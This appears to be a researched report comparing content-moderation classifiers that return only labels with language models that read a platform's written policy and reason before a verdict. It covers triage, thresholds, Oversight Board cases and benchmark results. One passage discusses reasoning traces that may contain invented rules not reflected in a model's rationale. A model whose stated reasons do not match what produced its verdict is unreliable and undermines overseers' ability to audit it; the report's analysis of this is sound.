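# Content classifiers that reason over written policy, compared with classifiers that return only a label and a score

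## How platforms triage content, and what is claimed for reasoning classifiers

A content classifier is a program that assesses whether a post, comment, image or message breaks a platform's rules. Large platforms receive far more material than people could check, so they use classifiers to sort it, a process usually called triage. The system acts on some posts automatically, leaves others alone, and sends the rest to a human moderator.

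For most of the past decade, content classifiers have been label-only classifiers, which return a label such as "hate speech", usually with a score, and nothing else. A newer kind, the reasoning classifier, is a language model that takes the platform's written rules as part of its input, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and can return a short explanation naming the rule it applied. OpenAI, which makes one, claims that such explanations can reduce moderators' workload and increase trust in automated decisions.

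Automated moderation predates both kinds of classifier. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) traces it from spam filters and keyword blacklists, through software that recognises copies of known child-abuse images and terrorist material, to Facebook's 2017 announcement that it was using AI to find violent extremist posts. In 2020 the pandemic cut the number of human moderators at work just as social media use rose, and platforms automated much more of the work. EFF asked at the time for these arrangements to be temporary, but they weren't, and it now describes automated moderation as the norm.

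### From post to decision

A post can enter the system when another user reports it or a classifier flags it. A classifier then estimates how likely the post is to break a rule, and separate software uses that estimate to select an action. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes this division in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and the enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a review team. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post when the prediction is near-certain, and it ranks the post for human review when the prediction is less certain.

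Meta ranks posts in the review queue by how much harm they could do, how fast users are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule, rather than by order of arrival. A moderator then applies the policy and decides whether the post stays up. If the moderator removes the post, its author may also receive a strike, a recorded penalty that can lead to limits on the account. The author can appeal, and so can a user who reported a post that stayed up. On Meta's platforms, the last appeal goes to the Oversight Board, an independent body that takes a small number of cases and can overturn the company's decision.

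The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) traces two posts through this process. In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film clip in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Overlaid text named the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and the caption was a single monkey emoji. Meta's automated systems flagged the post as possible hateful conduct, but the classifier then labelled it non-violating. Twelve people reported it, but the system did not prioritise it for human review, and it stayed up. On appeal, a human reviewer also left it up. The second post, a comment in Ireland under a video condemning racism, drew 62 reports and was handled in much the same way, except that the classifier took no action because it could not confidently identify the comment's language, which was English. Meta removed both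 posts only after the Board had selected the cases. It blamed ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance and a routing fault that sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.

The Board chooses its cases, so these two failures don't show how often the system fails. They do show that a classifier's error can go uncorrected at every later stage. Meta told the Board that it now uses language models as a second check on some enforcement decisions, mainly on content already flagged for removal. Neither post had been flagged for removal, so a check at that stage would not have caught them.

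Meta has since said, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that it will move to "AI-first enforcement" once newer systems have consistently beaten its existing ones in tests. People will still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta reports that its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. It does not describe the test or say whether the systems work from written policy.

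### Scores, thresholds and errors

A label is the category that a classifier or a person assigns to a piece of content. A classifier often returns its label with a number called a confidence score. The training curriculum of TSPA, the professional association for people who enforce platforms' rules, gives the example of a hate-speech classifier whose score runs from 0 to 1. To act on scores, a platform sets one or more thresholds, each a value above which it takes some action. TSPA describes a system that removes anything scoring over 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review.

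Suppose a platform runs that system on 10,000 posts, of which 200 break its hate-speech rule. The counts in this example are invented, but most of the posts are permitted, as is the case on most platforms.

| Score | What the platform does | Rule-breaking posts | Permitted posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | Removes automatically | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | Sends to a moderator | 70 | 93 | 163 |
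| Below 0.8 | Leaves alone | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| All posts | | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Three measures can be calculated from such a table. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it flags. If every post scoring above 0.8 counts as flagged, the classifier has flagged 258 posts, 160 of them correctly, so its precision is 62%. Its recall is 160 out of 200, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 98 out of 9,800, or 1%.

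In this example, 93 of the 163 flagged posts break no rule, because there are so many permitted posts that even 1% of them is a large number. A false-positive rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what moderators will find in their queue.

At the 0.99 threshold, precision rises to about 95% and recall falls to 45%. For any given classifier, a higher threshold means fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. Platforms choose a threshold based partly on how many false positives they will tolerate and how many reviewers they have. Every post in the middle row scored at least 0.8, but only 43% of them break the rule, so it is safer to use scores to rank posts than to treat them as probabilities.

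All of these figures depend on human reviewers' labels being correct, but TSPA points out that even the most knowledgeable labellers are sometimes unsure how the policy applies.

### What a moderation policy contains

The rules are more intricate than a label like "hate speech" suggests. Meta's policy on adult sexual exploitation, which the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) examines in detail, has the usual rule, definition and exception. Meta removes imagery of non-consensual sexual touching, and under its definition of such touching, context determines whether consent was lacking. The exception covers posts that raise awareness, provided that they have no "entertainment or sensational context", the survivor is not identifiable, and there is no nudity. A post that meets those conditions can stay up behind an age restriction and a warning.

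Applying these parts is hard even for people. An Indian news organisation posted a video of a woman confronting a man who was groping her on a bus. Human reviewers and then policy specialists judged that it broke the policy, but the Board found that it met every condition of the exception. The case was difficult partly because ordinary reviewers could not apply the exception themselves and had to pass the case up to a specialist, and partly because Meta had never defined "sensational context", publicly or internally.

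Policies also contain examples, and some number their rules. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers a reasoning classifier the company released that October, recommends that a policy have four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria separating violations from permitted content, and short examples of borderline content. Its sample spam policy gives each rule an identifier, so the classifier can cite the exact rule behind a verdict. Rule SP2.a covers cold promotion, such as an unrequested advertisement for a course. SP4.a covers phishing, which the classifier should also escalate. SP0.d permits a single promotion in context, such as a welcome guide sent to a new subscriber.

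The rules that users can see are often only part of the policy. The South China Morning Post reported that until April 2018, Facebook published only a brief, general version of its standards and used a far more detailed internal document to decide individual cases. *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (Bickert, 2018) announced the release of the detailed guidelines and the first appeals against the removal of individual posts.

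Such documents are long for practical reasons. TSPA's *Policy Models* explains that large review teams spread over many countries interpret guidelines differently unless the guidelines are extensive. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a classifier that takes written policy as input, adds that platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion. Policy teams therefore write black-and-white rules for them, with provisions for many edge cases and instructions on when to escalate.

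Meta's public and internal rules still differed after publication. The internal guidance includes a list of emojis that can signal a dehumanising comparison. In a 2025 decision on two posts about transgender people, the Oversight Board described exceptions that had appeared only in non-public guidance. The bus-harassment decision found a conflict between the two sets of rules. Meta's public rule on "creepshots", sexualised images taken in secret, depends on an intent to mock, sexualise or identify the person shown. The internal guidance treats footage of public masturbation that identifies the man as a violation even when the poster is condemning him. A classifier working from the public text and a moderator working from the internal text could therefore reach different decisions on the same post, even if each applied its own text correctly, so it matters which document a company means when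 it claims that its classifier follows "the policy".

### How a label-only classifier learns a rule

A traditional label-only classifier never receives either document. Its developers give it examples of content with the correct labels, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match them. According to TSPA, the best labels come from trained moderators because they know the policy. User reports are a worse source, partly because some people file false reports to harass others. Meta trains its classifiers on reports that human reviewers have already decided.

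The classifier learns the rule only as a pattern in past decisions. Suppose Meta accepts the Board's recommendation to widen the awareness-raising exception from sexual touching to other forms of sexual violence. Some posts that reviewers rightly removed last year would now be permitted, so their old labels would be wrong as training data. Someone would have to find those posts, relabel them and retrain the model. Fortune (2025) reports that companies building classifiers to screen AI systems also had to collect new examples when a policy changed. The work multiplies because, as Chakrabarti and colleagues note, platforms often train a separate model for each policy.

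A policy-conditioned classifier receives the written rules each time it makes a decision, so an edit to the rules can take effect at once and is no longer a reason to retrain. The other reason TSPA gives for retraining still applies: spam, hate speech and misinformation keep changing even when the rules stay the same.

### What OpenAI claims for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI made an early version of the case in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), promising to cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours and to relieve the mental burden on human moderators. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it presented two reasoning models that anyone can download and that interpret whatever policy a developer supplies. It added a set of ready-written policies for the models in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

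The fullest statement of the claim is in one paragraph of the user guide that OpenAI prepared with ROOST, an organisation that builds open-source safety tools. The paragraph contrasts gpt-oss-safeguard with "traditional classifiers that only provide labels and confidence scores". OpenAI writes that the new model judges a post, gives its reasons, names the rules it applied and "surfaces cases requiring human judgment". According to the guide, this "can reduce the cognitive load on human moderators" and make automated decisions more transparent and trusted.

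That is at least six claims in two sentences, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

The other claims depend on the model evaluating content well, and OpenAI is modest about how well it does so. OpenAI warns in the same guide that traditional classifiers trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on a given task, and that they are faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* repeats the warning for classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels. The case for the reasoning model is thus strongest where no such training set exists, for instance when a rule is new. A further, unstated claim is that the model's confidence output can be used for triage. Triage with thresholds requires a way to rank posts, but the guide's sample output gives confidence only as the word "high".

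Explaining a decision could mean giving reasons that a reader finds convincing, or giving a faithful account of what actually produced the verdict. The guide treats the model's reasoning as a record for auditors, and that use requires a faithful account. Citing a rule is narrower and easier to check, because the cited rule has to exist in the policy and govern the post. A classifier could reach the right verdict and still cite the wrong rule, which would mislead a user who wanted to appeal.

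To surface cases for human judgment, the model must identify the posts it is likely to get wrong and those that the policy reserves for people. The Brazilian football post is a useful test because the classifier returned a wrong verdict and nothing in the system marked the case as doubtful.

Researchers can test all of this with experiments on the model and a set of posts with agreed answers. But testing the claims about cognitive load and trust requires studies of moderators and users, and the guide neither reports nor cites any. It says only that these benefits "can" occur, which would be true even if they were rare or small. A rationale might save a moderator from searching through a long policy, or it might only add to their reading.

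Much of the research that might fill the gap concerns guardrails, which are classifiers that screen the prompts and replies of an AI system. Fortune describes gpt-oss-safeguard itself in those terms. A chatbot exchange usually includes its context, but the football post made sense only to someone who knew about racist abuse in Spanish stadiums. Good results on chatbot prompts may therefore not carry over to posts like it.

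OpenAI does not specify whose trust it means. A moderator may see the full rationale, while the author of a removed post sees only what the platform chooses to pass on. More trust is also not always better, because a fluent explanation may lead a moderator to accept a wrong verdict, an error that researchers call overreliance.

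## Three differences: reading the policy, reasoning before the verdict, and giving reasons

OpenAI compares gpt-oss-safeguard with "traditional classifiers", but the two differ in three ways: whether they read the policy, reason before the verdict, and give reasons afterwards. If a platform switched to gpt-oss-safeguard and its moderators then worked faster, any of these differences could be the cause.

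Reading the policy, reasoning before the verdict, and giving reasons are separate design choices. A policy-conditioned classifier reads the rules, but it reasons before the verdict only if it first generates a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the case. It gives reasons if it returns something for people to read, such as a rationale (a short explanation) or a policy citation (the identifier of the rule it applied).

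Four published models combine these properties differently: Llama Guard, CoPE, GuardReasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard is a family of guardrails from Meta, whose *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents the fourth version. CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) comes from Zentropi, a company founded by Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail of the same name that was trained to write out reasoning steps.

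| Classifier | Reads the platform's policy? | Reasons before the verdict? | Gives people reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | No, it applies categories learned in training (with a caveat below) | No | Only a category code |
| CoPE | Yes | No | No |
| GuardReasoner | No, it applies a notion of harm learned in training | Yes | Only its reasoning trace |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the policy asks for them |

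Few classifiers do all three. Chakrabarti and colleagues list eleven moderation models besides their own. Three take the policy as a prompt and three write out reasoning, but only gpt-oss-safeguard does both.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a guardrail model that lets a developer supply a custom policy and turn reasoning on or off with an instruction at the end of the prompt. In the documented example, which uses NVIDIA's standard categories, a user asks how to shoplift and the chatbot refuses. In both settings, the model labels the request harmful and the reply unharmful. With reasoning on, it first writes two sentences that place the request under illegal activity and note the refusal.

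### A harassment policy and a quoted slur

Suppose a discussion forum has the following policy, invented for illustration:

- H1: A post must not contain a slur.
- H2: A post must not threaten anyone with violence.
- H3: A post must not urge other users to contact or insult someone.
- Exception: A post may repeat a slur or a threat in order to report it.

A user then writes: "Someone answered my photo with 'go home, [slur]'. I've reported the account. Is anyone else getting these?" The real post spells out the slur. H1 alone would forbid the post, but the exception applies, so it should stay up.

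The outputs below are invented too, but each follows the model's documented format.

| Classifier | What it receives | What it returns if it permits the post | What it returns if it wrongly flags the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | The post and a list of Meta's categories | "safe" | "unsafe", then S10, the code for hate |
| CoPE | The forum's policy and the post | 0 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner | The post and a general instruction to assess harm | Reasoning steps, then "unharmful" | Reasoning steps, then "harmful" |
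| gpt-oss-safeguard | The forum's policy and the post | A reasoning trace, then 0 and a rationale based on the exception | A reasoning trace, then 1, the identifier H1 and a rationale |

A moderator who checks the wrong verdicts in the last column gets very different information from each model. CoPE's output of 1 doesn't show what went wrong. Llama Guard's code at least narrows the problem to hate. GuardReasoner's steps might show that the model treated the quoted insult as the author's own words, but they can't cite H1 or the exception, because the model never received either.

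Llama Guard's categories are less fixed than its row suggests, because they are part of the prompt and a developer can rewrite their descriptions. Meta's default list has fourteen categories, written for a chatbot's output and ranging from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. None is specifically for harassment. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes how a developer can supply new category names, with or without descriptions, either on their own or with two to four examples for each category. The forum could therefore paste H1 to H3 and the exception into the prompt.

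Llama Guard and CoPE therefore differ mostly in training. Meta trained Llama Guard on one set of guidelines, so a developer who supplies another relies on the model's general ability to adapt. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, which describes CoPE's second generation, reports that classifiers with built-in categories tend to flag too much, or to miss criteria outside those categories, when they apply someone else's policy. Zentropi makes a competing model, but its assessment is consistent with how Meta trained Llama Guard.

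Liu and colleagues describe GuardReasoner's categories as open-ended because the model can name a kind of harm that appears on no list, but its standard for what counts as harmful comes from training. They took four existing datasets of labelled chatbot exchanges and gave each exchange, with its correct label, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote reasoning steps leading to that label. They then trained GuardReasoner on about 127,000 of these examples, which contain 460,000 steps. If the forum decided to forbid quoted slurs as well, GuardReasoner's standard input would have no place for the new rule.

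### How CoPE learns to read a policy

CoPE answers with a single token, the unit in which language models read and write text. Making that token depend on the policy takes some work, because a language model already associates slurs with hate speech and can often predict the label without the rules. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, writes that even leading general-purpose models tend to classify in line with their own safety training.

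Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut with a method they call Contradictory Example Training, which shows the model the same content under different policies that require different answers. Under the forum's policy, the quoted slur should get a 0. Without the exception, the same post should get a 1. A model that reacts only to the slur will get one of the two wrong.

The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and self-harm, and four stricter or more permissive versions of each. For some subjects it also made versions that differed only in small definitions, such as whether the policy protected a particular group. Those subjects had roughly 15 to 25 policies each, all applied to the same content.

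This only works if each policy gives one clear answer for each post. If the wording is vague, the model can again succeed by guessing what seems offensive. The team looked for vague wording with a procedure it calls Binocular Labeling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both wordings.
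3. People review the posts on which the two sets of labels differ, and correct the labels.
4. The team revises the policy and repeats the process until the two sets agree closely, with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the maximum.)

SafetyKit reasons step by step, in several passes. CoPE learned largely from SafetyKit's labels, which people had partly corrected, but it learned to give the answer without the reasoning steps.

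CoPE-B, the successor Zentropi released in May 2026, accepts up to 256,000 tokens of policy and content combined, compared with 8,000 for the original, but it still outputs only one token. That token covers the whole policy, so the forum can't tell from a 1 whether the post contains a slur, a threat or a call to pile on. The forum could find out by submitting H1, H2 and H3 as three separate policies, with the exception attached to the first two. This would be clumsy, but it would identify the broken rule without a model that reasons.

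### What happens inside gpt-oss-safeguard

Chat models take input as separate messages. The system message holds standing instructions, and the user message normally holds what a person types. According to OpenAI's user guide, gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy in the system message and the content to classify in the user message. The forum would send the same system message with every post until it changed its rules.

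The system message also sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, with medium as the default. At higher effort, the model considers more factors and traces how several parts of the policy interact, which matters when a post's label depends on how H1 relates to an exception. Lower effort gives faster answers on simple cases. OpenAI advises developers who want to save time to lower the effort and, ideally, not to cap the output length, because the model needs enough tokens to reason.

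The model then works through the policy in a reasoning channel before writing its decision in an output channel. Both channels are part of harmony, the response format OpenAI trained the model on, and the model doesn't work correctly without that format. Because the channels are separate, the forum's software can act on the output channel alone, and the forum can store the reasoning in case someone wants to audit the decision.

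The policy has to specify the output format, and OpenAI's guide describes three. The guide recommends stating the format near the top of the policy and repeating it just before the examples. It also recommends stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict, so the forum should write that the exception overrides H1 and H2.

With the binary format, the model returns one character. For the quoted slur, that should be:

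`0`

OpenAI suggests this format when speed matters more than knowing why the model reached its verdict. gpt-oss-safeguard still reasons in a separate channel before its verdict, but the output gives no reason, so a moderator who sees only the output learns no more than they would from CoPE.

In the second format the model adds the identifier of the category or rule that the post breaks. If it wrongly flagged the post, it would return:

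`{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "H1"}`

If it correctly permitted the post, it would return:

`{"violation": 0, "policy_category": null}`

This is a weakness for posts like the example. The exception decided the case, but the output looks the same as it would for a post about gardening. A moderator handling a complaint about the slur would have to work out again why the post stayed up.

The richest format has rule identifiers, a confidence level and a rationale. OpenAI's sample covers only a violation, but the forum could adapt it by numbering the exception H0, much as OpenAI's sample spam policy numbers what it permits, and asking for identifiers on permitted posts too. The output might then be:

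```
{
  "violation": 0,
  "policy_category": null,
  "rule_ids": ["H0"],
  "confidence": "high",
  "rationale": "The post quotes a slur in order to report it."
}
```

OpenAI says the model reasons more carefully when the policy requires a rationale, though its guide reports no measurement of this. It could be true even though the model writes the rationale last, because the model reads the request for one in the system message before it starts reasoning.

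### Why the trace and the rationale are different texts

The model writes the reasoning trace and the rationale at different points and under different instructions, so the rationale is not necessarily a summary of the trace.

For the quoted slur, a trace might read: "There is a slur, so check H1. It is in quotation marks, and the author attributes it to another account, which they say they reported. The exception seems to apply. The post doesn't ask people to contact the account, only whether others have had the same messages, so H3 is not relevant." The classifier then gives the verdict, followed by the one-sentence rationale.

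This order is deliberate. OpenAI's guide tells developers to ask the model to "decide, then justify briefly", in one or two sentences or a few bullet points, without going step by step. In its sample output, the verdict is the first field and the rationale is the last. A language model generates each token based only on the text before it. The reasoning trace can therefore influence the verdict, and the verdict can influence the rationale, but the rationale cannot change the verdict.

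The raw trace and the rationale also have different intended readers. According to OpenAI's Hugging Face model page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the raw trace is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. The rationale is short enough to fit on a moderator's screen, and a platform could send it to the person who wrote the post.

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on the models, says that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on their reasoning traces, meaning it did not train the traces to look presentable. OpenAI links this choice to the wider aim of keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. As a result, a trace can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply.

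Suppose the model wrote in its trace for the quoted slur that the forum allows slurs in posts with fewer than 30 words, a rule that doesn't exist. It might still permit the post and return the same rationale as before, that the user quoted the slur to report it. A moderator would see a correct verdict and a reason that looks correct, and would notice the error only by opening the trace. The model can also produce a sound trace and then a careless rationale. Checking one text therefore doesn't replace checking the other, and neither is guaranteed to show what actually produced the verdict.

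GuardReasoner has no such division. It writes its steps and then its labels, and the steps are the only explanation anyone gets.

### Testing a rule before it is in force

Unlike a classifier trained on past decisions, a model that reads the policy can apply a rule that nobody has enforced yet. OpenAI suggests that policy teams test a new or revised policy with gpt-oss-safeguard before releasing it, to find overly broad definitions, unclear examples and borderline cases.

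The forum might agree on the right answer for each of a few dozen posts, then test its exception on them. Besides the original post, the set could include one that quotes the slur and tells followers to "let him know what you think", which breaks H3. Another could put the slur in quotation marks only to mock the person it describes. If the model permits the mocking post, the team would recheck the exception's wording.

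The problem is probably the phrase "in order to report it", which requires a judgment about the author's purpose. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote their own policies without rules that depended on inferring an author's intentions. The forum could try allowing a post to repeat a slur or a threat if it attributes the words to someone else and objects to them, since both are visible in the text. It could then rerun the same posts to see which verdicts changed.

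CoPE can do this as well as gpt-oss-safeguard, up to a point. It returns a new 0 or 1 for each post but doesn't show which phrase in the draft changed the label. A written explanation is useful here. When Chakrabarti and colleagues revised their own policies during Binocular Labeling, they used the explanations SafetyKit generated for its labels.

In January 2026, after users had been getting the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, Willner built a classifier for such requests from examples posted on X. He reports that a solid first draft of the policy took thirty minutes and refining the edge cases took another thirty. He had not tried it on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there. Any policy that a team adjusts until it works on one collection of posts may do worse on others, so the team needs to keep some posts out of the drafting for testing.

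A policy can also become tailored to one model. Zentropi advises customers who move from the original CoPE to CoPE-B to revise their policies, because the newer model can apply the same text differently. ROOST, which hosts shared "policy packs" that platforms can adopt, tells platforms to check that a pack suits their setup. A successful test shows that one model applies the draft as the team intended, but human moderators may still interpret it differently, so a platform that uses both would have to test the draft on both.

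OpenAI also suggests comparing alternative definitions on live content, which would give more realistic results than a prepared set. But two users could then get different decisions on the same post because the platform assigned them to different versions of the rule, and that would be awkward to explain in an appeal.

### How much comes from reading the policy alone

CoPE's makers initially suggested having the model reason. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) explained how to give a written policy to a general-purpose language model and suggested telling it to think step by step. Their sample policy had a category for hateful language inside a passage that is not hateful as a whole, which would roughly cover the quoted slur. They found this use of general-purpose models brittle, and too slow and expensive for real-time moderation, and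 they hoped for smaller models that specialised in interpreting policies.

CoPE, their attempt at one, kept the policy and dropped the visible reasoning. They now argue for it mainly on the basis of what policy reading allows. A platform can change its rules without retraining a model, compare several wordings of a rule, apply different rules in different regions, and let each community enforce its own. None of these benefits requires the model to write anything before its verdict. On this view, much of what people credit to reasoning classifiers comes from giving the classifier the rules.

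That argument seems right about flexibility, but it is less clear that it holds for the quality of the verdicts. Zentropi reports that CoPE-B did better on average than the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on Zentropi's own test set, so a model can evidently apply a policy well without a reasoning trace. But the two models differ in much more than reasoning, and CoPE-B trained on other material from the same internal dataset as the test set. NVIDIA's switch allows a fairer comparison because the model and the policy stay the same. NVIDIA says that reasoning improves performance on complex or new custom policies, while the faster mode is very effective for standard safety categories. A forum with an unusual exception is closer to the complex or custom policies.

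In their 2025 paper, Chakrabarti and colleagues planned to train CoPE to explain its decisions, which they expected to help moderators and increase transparency and trust. CoPE-B, released in 2026, does not yet do this. If a later version returned its 0 or 1 first and then an explanation, it would read the policy and give people reasons, but it would not reason in writing before deciding. None of the four models above has this combination.

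## Whether reasoning makes verdicts more accurate, and what it costs

In controlled tests, classifiers that apply a fixed definition of harm are about as accurate without a reasoning trace as with one. Most of the measured gains are on difficult or newly changed policies. Reasoning makes each verdict several times slower. In one comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard did worse at its slowest setting than at its fastest.

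### OpenAI's accuracy figures

OpenAI's technical report for gpt-oss-safeguard gives results from one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, the model received a text to classify and several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy.

| Model | Internal test: all policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
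| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Safety Reasoner is an internal OpenAI model, and gpt-5-thinking is a much larger general-purpose model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from the two gpt-oss models, which are also general-purpose. ToxicChat is a public dataset of queries that people typed to a chatbot.

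A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy, because a text counts as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. For example, if there were ten policies and the model judged each correctly 92.6% of the time, independently of the rest, it would get all ten right for only 46% of texts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the score can't be converted into accuracy on a single policy.

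The most useful comparison is between each gpt-oss-safeguard model and the gpt-oss model of the same size. Training the models to apply written policies raised their scores on the internal test by about 14 and 12 percentage points. But every model in the table reasons before it answers, so the table can't show whether reasoning helps. It also omits classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labels, which OpenAI says can still do better.

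Liu and colleagues compared their reasoning model, GuardReasoner, with Llama Guard 3, a label-only classifier from Meta. Across 13 benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner beat Llama Guard 3, which is the same size, by an average of 20.84 points of F1. It also beat GPT-4o, which they had reason step by step, by 5.74 points. Reasoning alone can't explain the gap with GPT-4o, since both models reasoned. It may not explain the gap with Llama Guard 3 either, because the two models were trained on different data.

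### One model trained with and without reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, removed that difference. Each of GuardReasoner's 127,465 training examples has both labels and reasoning steps, so Na could use the same examples to train one version of a base model to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and another version to write only the verdict. Na kept the training schedule the same and trained each version three times to see how much the scores varied by chance.

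The scores below are averages over three tasks: deciding whether a prompt is harmful, whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The main result is the Llama row, where the difference of 0.07 is well within the variation between training runs, so reasoning had no measurable effect. T5 scored seven points lower when it reasoned, but Na gives this less weight because models of that type can make errors when they build on their own generated text.

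ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once and returns a label without writing anything. Na's trained version, LeanGuard, scored slightly higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which reached 82.05 and 82.50. ModernBERT is also newer than the base models GuardReasoner uses, so Na claims only that a small label-only classifier is good enough for these benchmarks, not that encoders are better in general.

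Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning model. An encoder runs once per text, while a reasoning model runs again for every token it writes. For a trace of T tokens, Na estimates that the reasoning model needs at least (T + 1) × (1.24 / 0.395) times the encoder's computation, and traces run to roughly a hundred tokens. This probably overstates the gap, because the formula assumes that the model rereads the whole input for every new token, whereas serving software normally stores and reuses earlier calculations. The delay is harder to avoid, since the model still has to write its tokens one after another.

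LeanGuard also performed well when trained on bad labels, which matters for platforms whose reviewers disagree. Its F1 fell only to 80.56 when Na corrupted 30% of the training labels. But Na ran this test on label-only models, so it doesn't show that a reasoning model would have done worse.

LeanGuard still reached 81.43 when trained on a quarter of the labelled examples, about 32,000. Na argues that it can therefore be retrained with few resources when policies change, but a platform that has just written a rule has no labelled examples for it.

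None of the models in Na's comparison reads a policy, so the result applies most directly to small guardrails that have a fixed definition of harm and learned to reason by imitating written traces. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations that include images, where a label-only guardrail matched a reasoning one at judging chatbot replies. Its analysis suggests that the image-processing part of the model may limit both kinds of guardrail.

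### Why a trace might add nothing

Na also gives a theoretical reason to expect this result. The model generates the trace R from the input X, so R can't contain any evidence about the correct verdict Y that was not already in X. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; R | X) = 0. In the earlier example of a forum user who quotes a slur to report it, a trace might mention the quotation marks and the reported account, but both were already in the post.

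Na concedes that this argument is about information, not computation. In long multiplication, for example, the two numbers determine the answer, so the intermediate steps add no information, but most people can't find the answer without writing them down. A trace could help a classifier in the same way if the decision takes several steps.

According to Na, reasoning doesn't make verdicts more accurate on the standard benchmarks. Writing a fresh reasoning trace rarely changed the verdict. The decision also turned out to be simple, which leaves little for a trace to work out. Na found that a single weighted sum of LeanGuard's internal activations ranked a randomly chosen harmful text above a harmless one about 93% of the time.

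Na predicts that reasoning should help where a policy takes several steps to apply, where rules combine several conditions, or where the classifier has to look something up. The forum's exception for reported slurs is a small example of the first two.

*Tool-MCoT* (2026) gives two examples of the third prediction, both from a set of hateful memes. In the first, a model without reasoning labelled a friendly birthday message racist because it contained a reclaimed slur. With reasoning and information from an outside tool, it recognised the setting and labelled the message correctly. In the second, it recognised a Nazi crematorium that it had previously missed. These examples were selected, and the tool supplied facts as well as prompting the model to think, so they illustrate the prediction but don't test it.

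### Hard policies and changed rules

Two guardrails that read policies and can run with or without reasoning provide better tests. The first is AdaGuard, which Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues developed at the bank Capital One (*ADAGUARD*, 2026). They tested it on policies it had not seen in training, after sorting the cases into easy and hard by how often three other models agreed on the verdict.

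Reasoning made little difference on the easy cases. On the hard ones it raised F1 by 7 to 9 points in early versions of the model built on Google's Gemma. In a weaker model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron, it raised F1 from 21.8 to 44.9.

Reasoning also made some correct verdicts wrong. Near the end of training, when the Gemma version chose to reason, it corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time and reversed a correct one about 17% of the time. For the Nemotron version, the figures were 20% and 18%. The net gain is much smaller than a few hand-picked successes would suggest.

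The second is SingGuard, a guardrail for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on content whose correct label depended on the rules given to the model. Accuracy was 71.95% when the model answered directly and 74.15% when it first checked each rule in writing. On benchmarks with fixed categories, checking the rules first raised F1 by half a point for text prompts and lowered it by slightly more for text replies.

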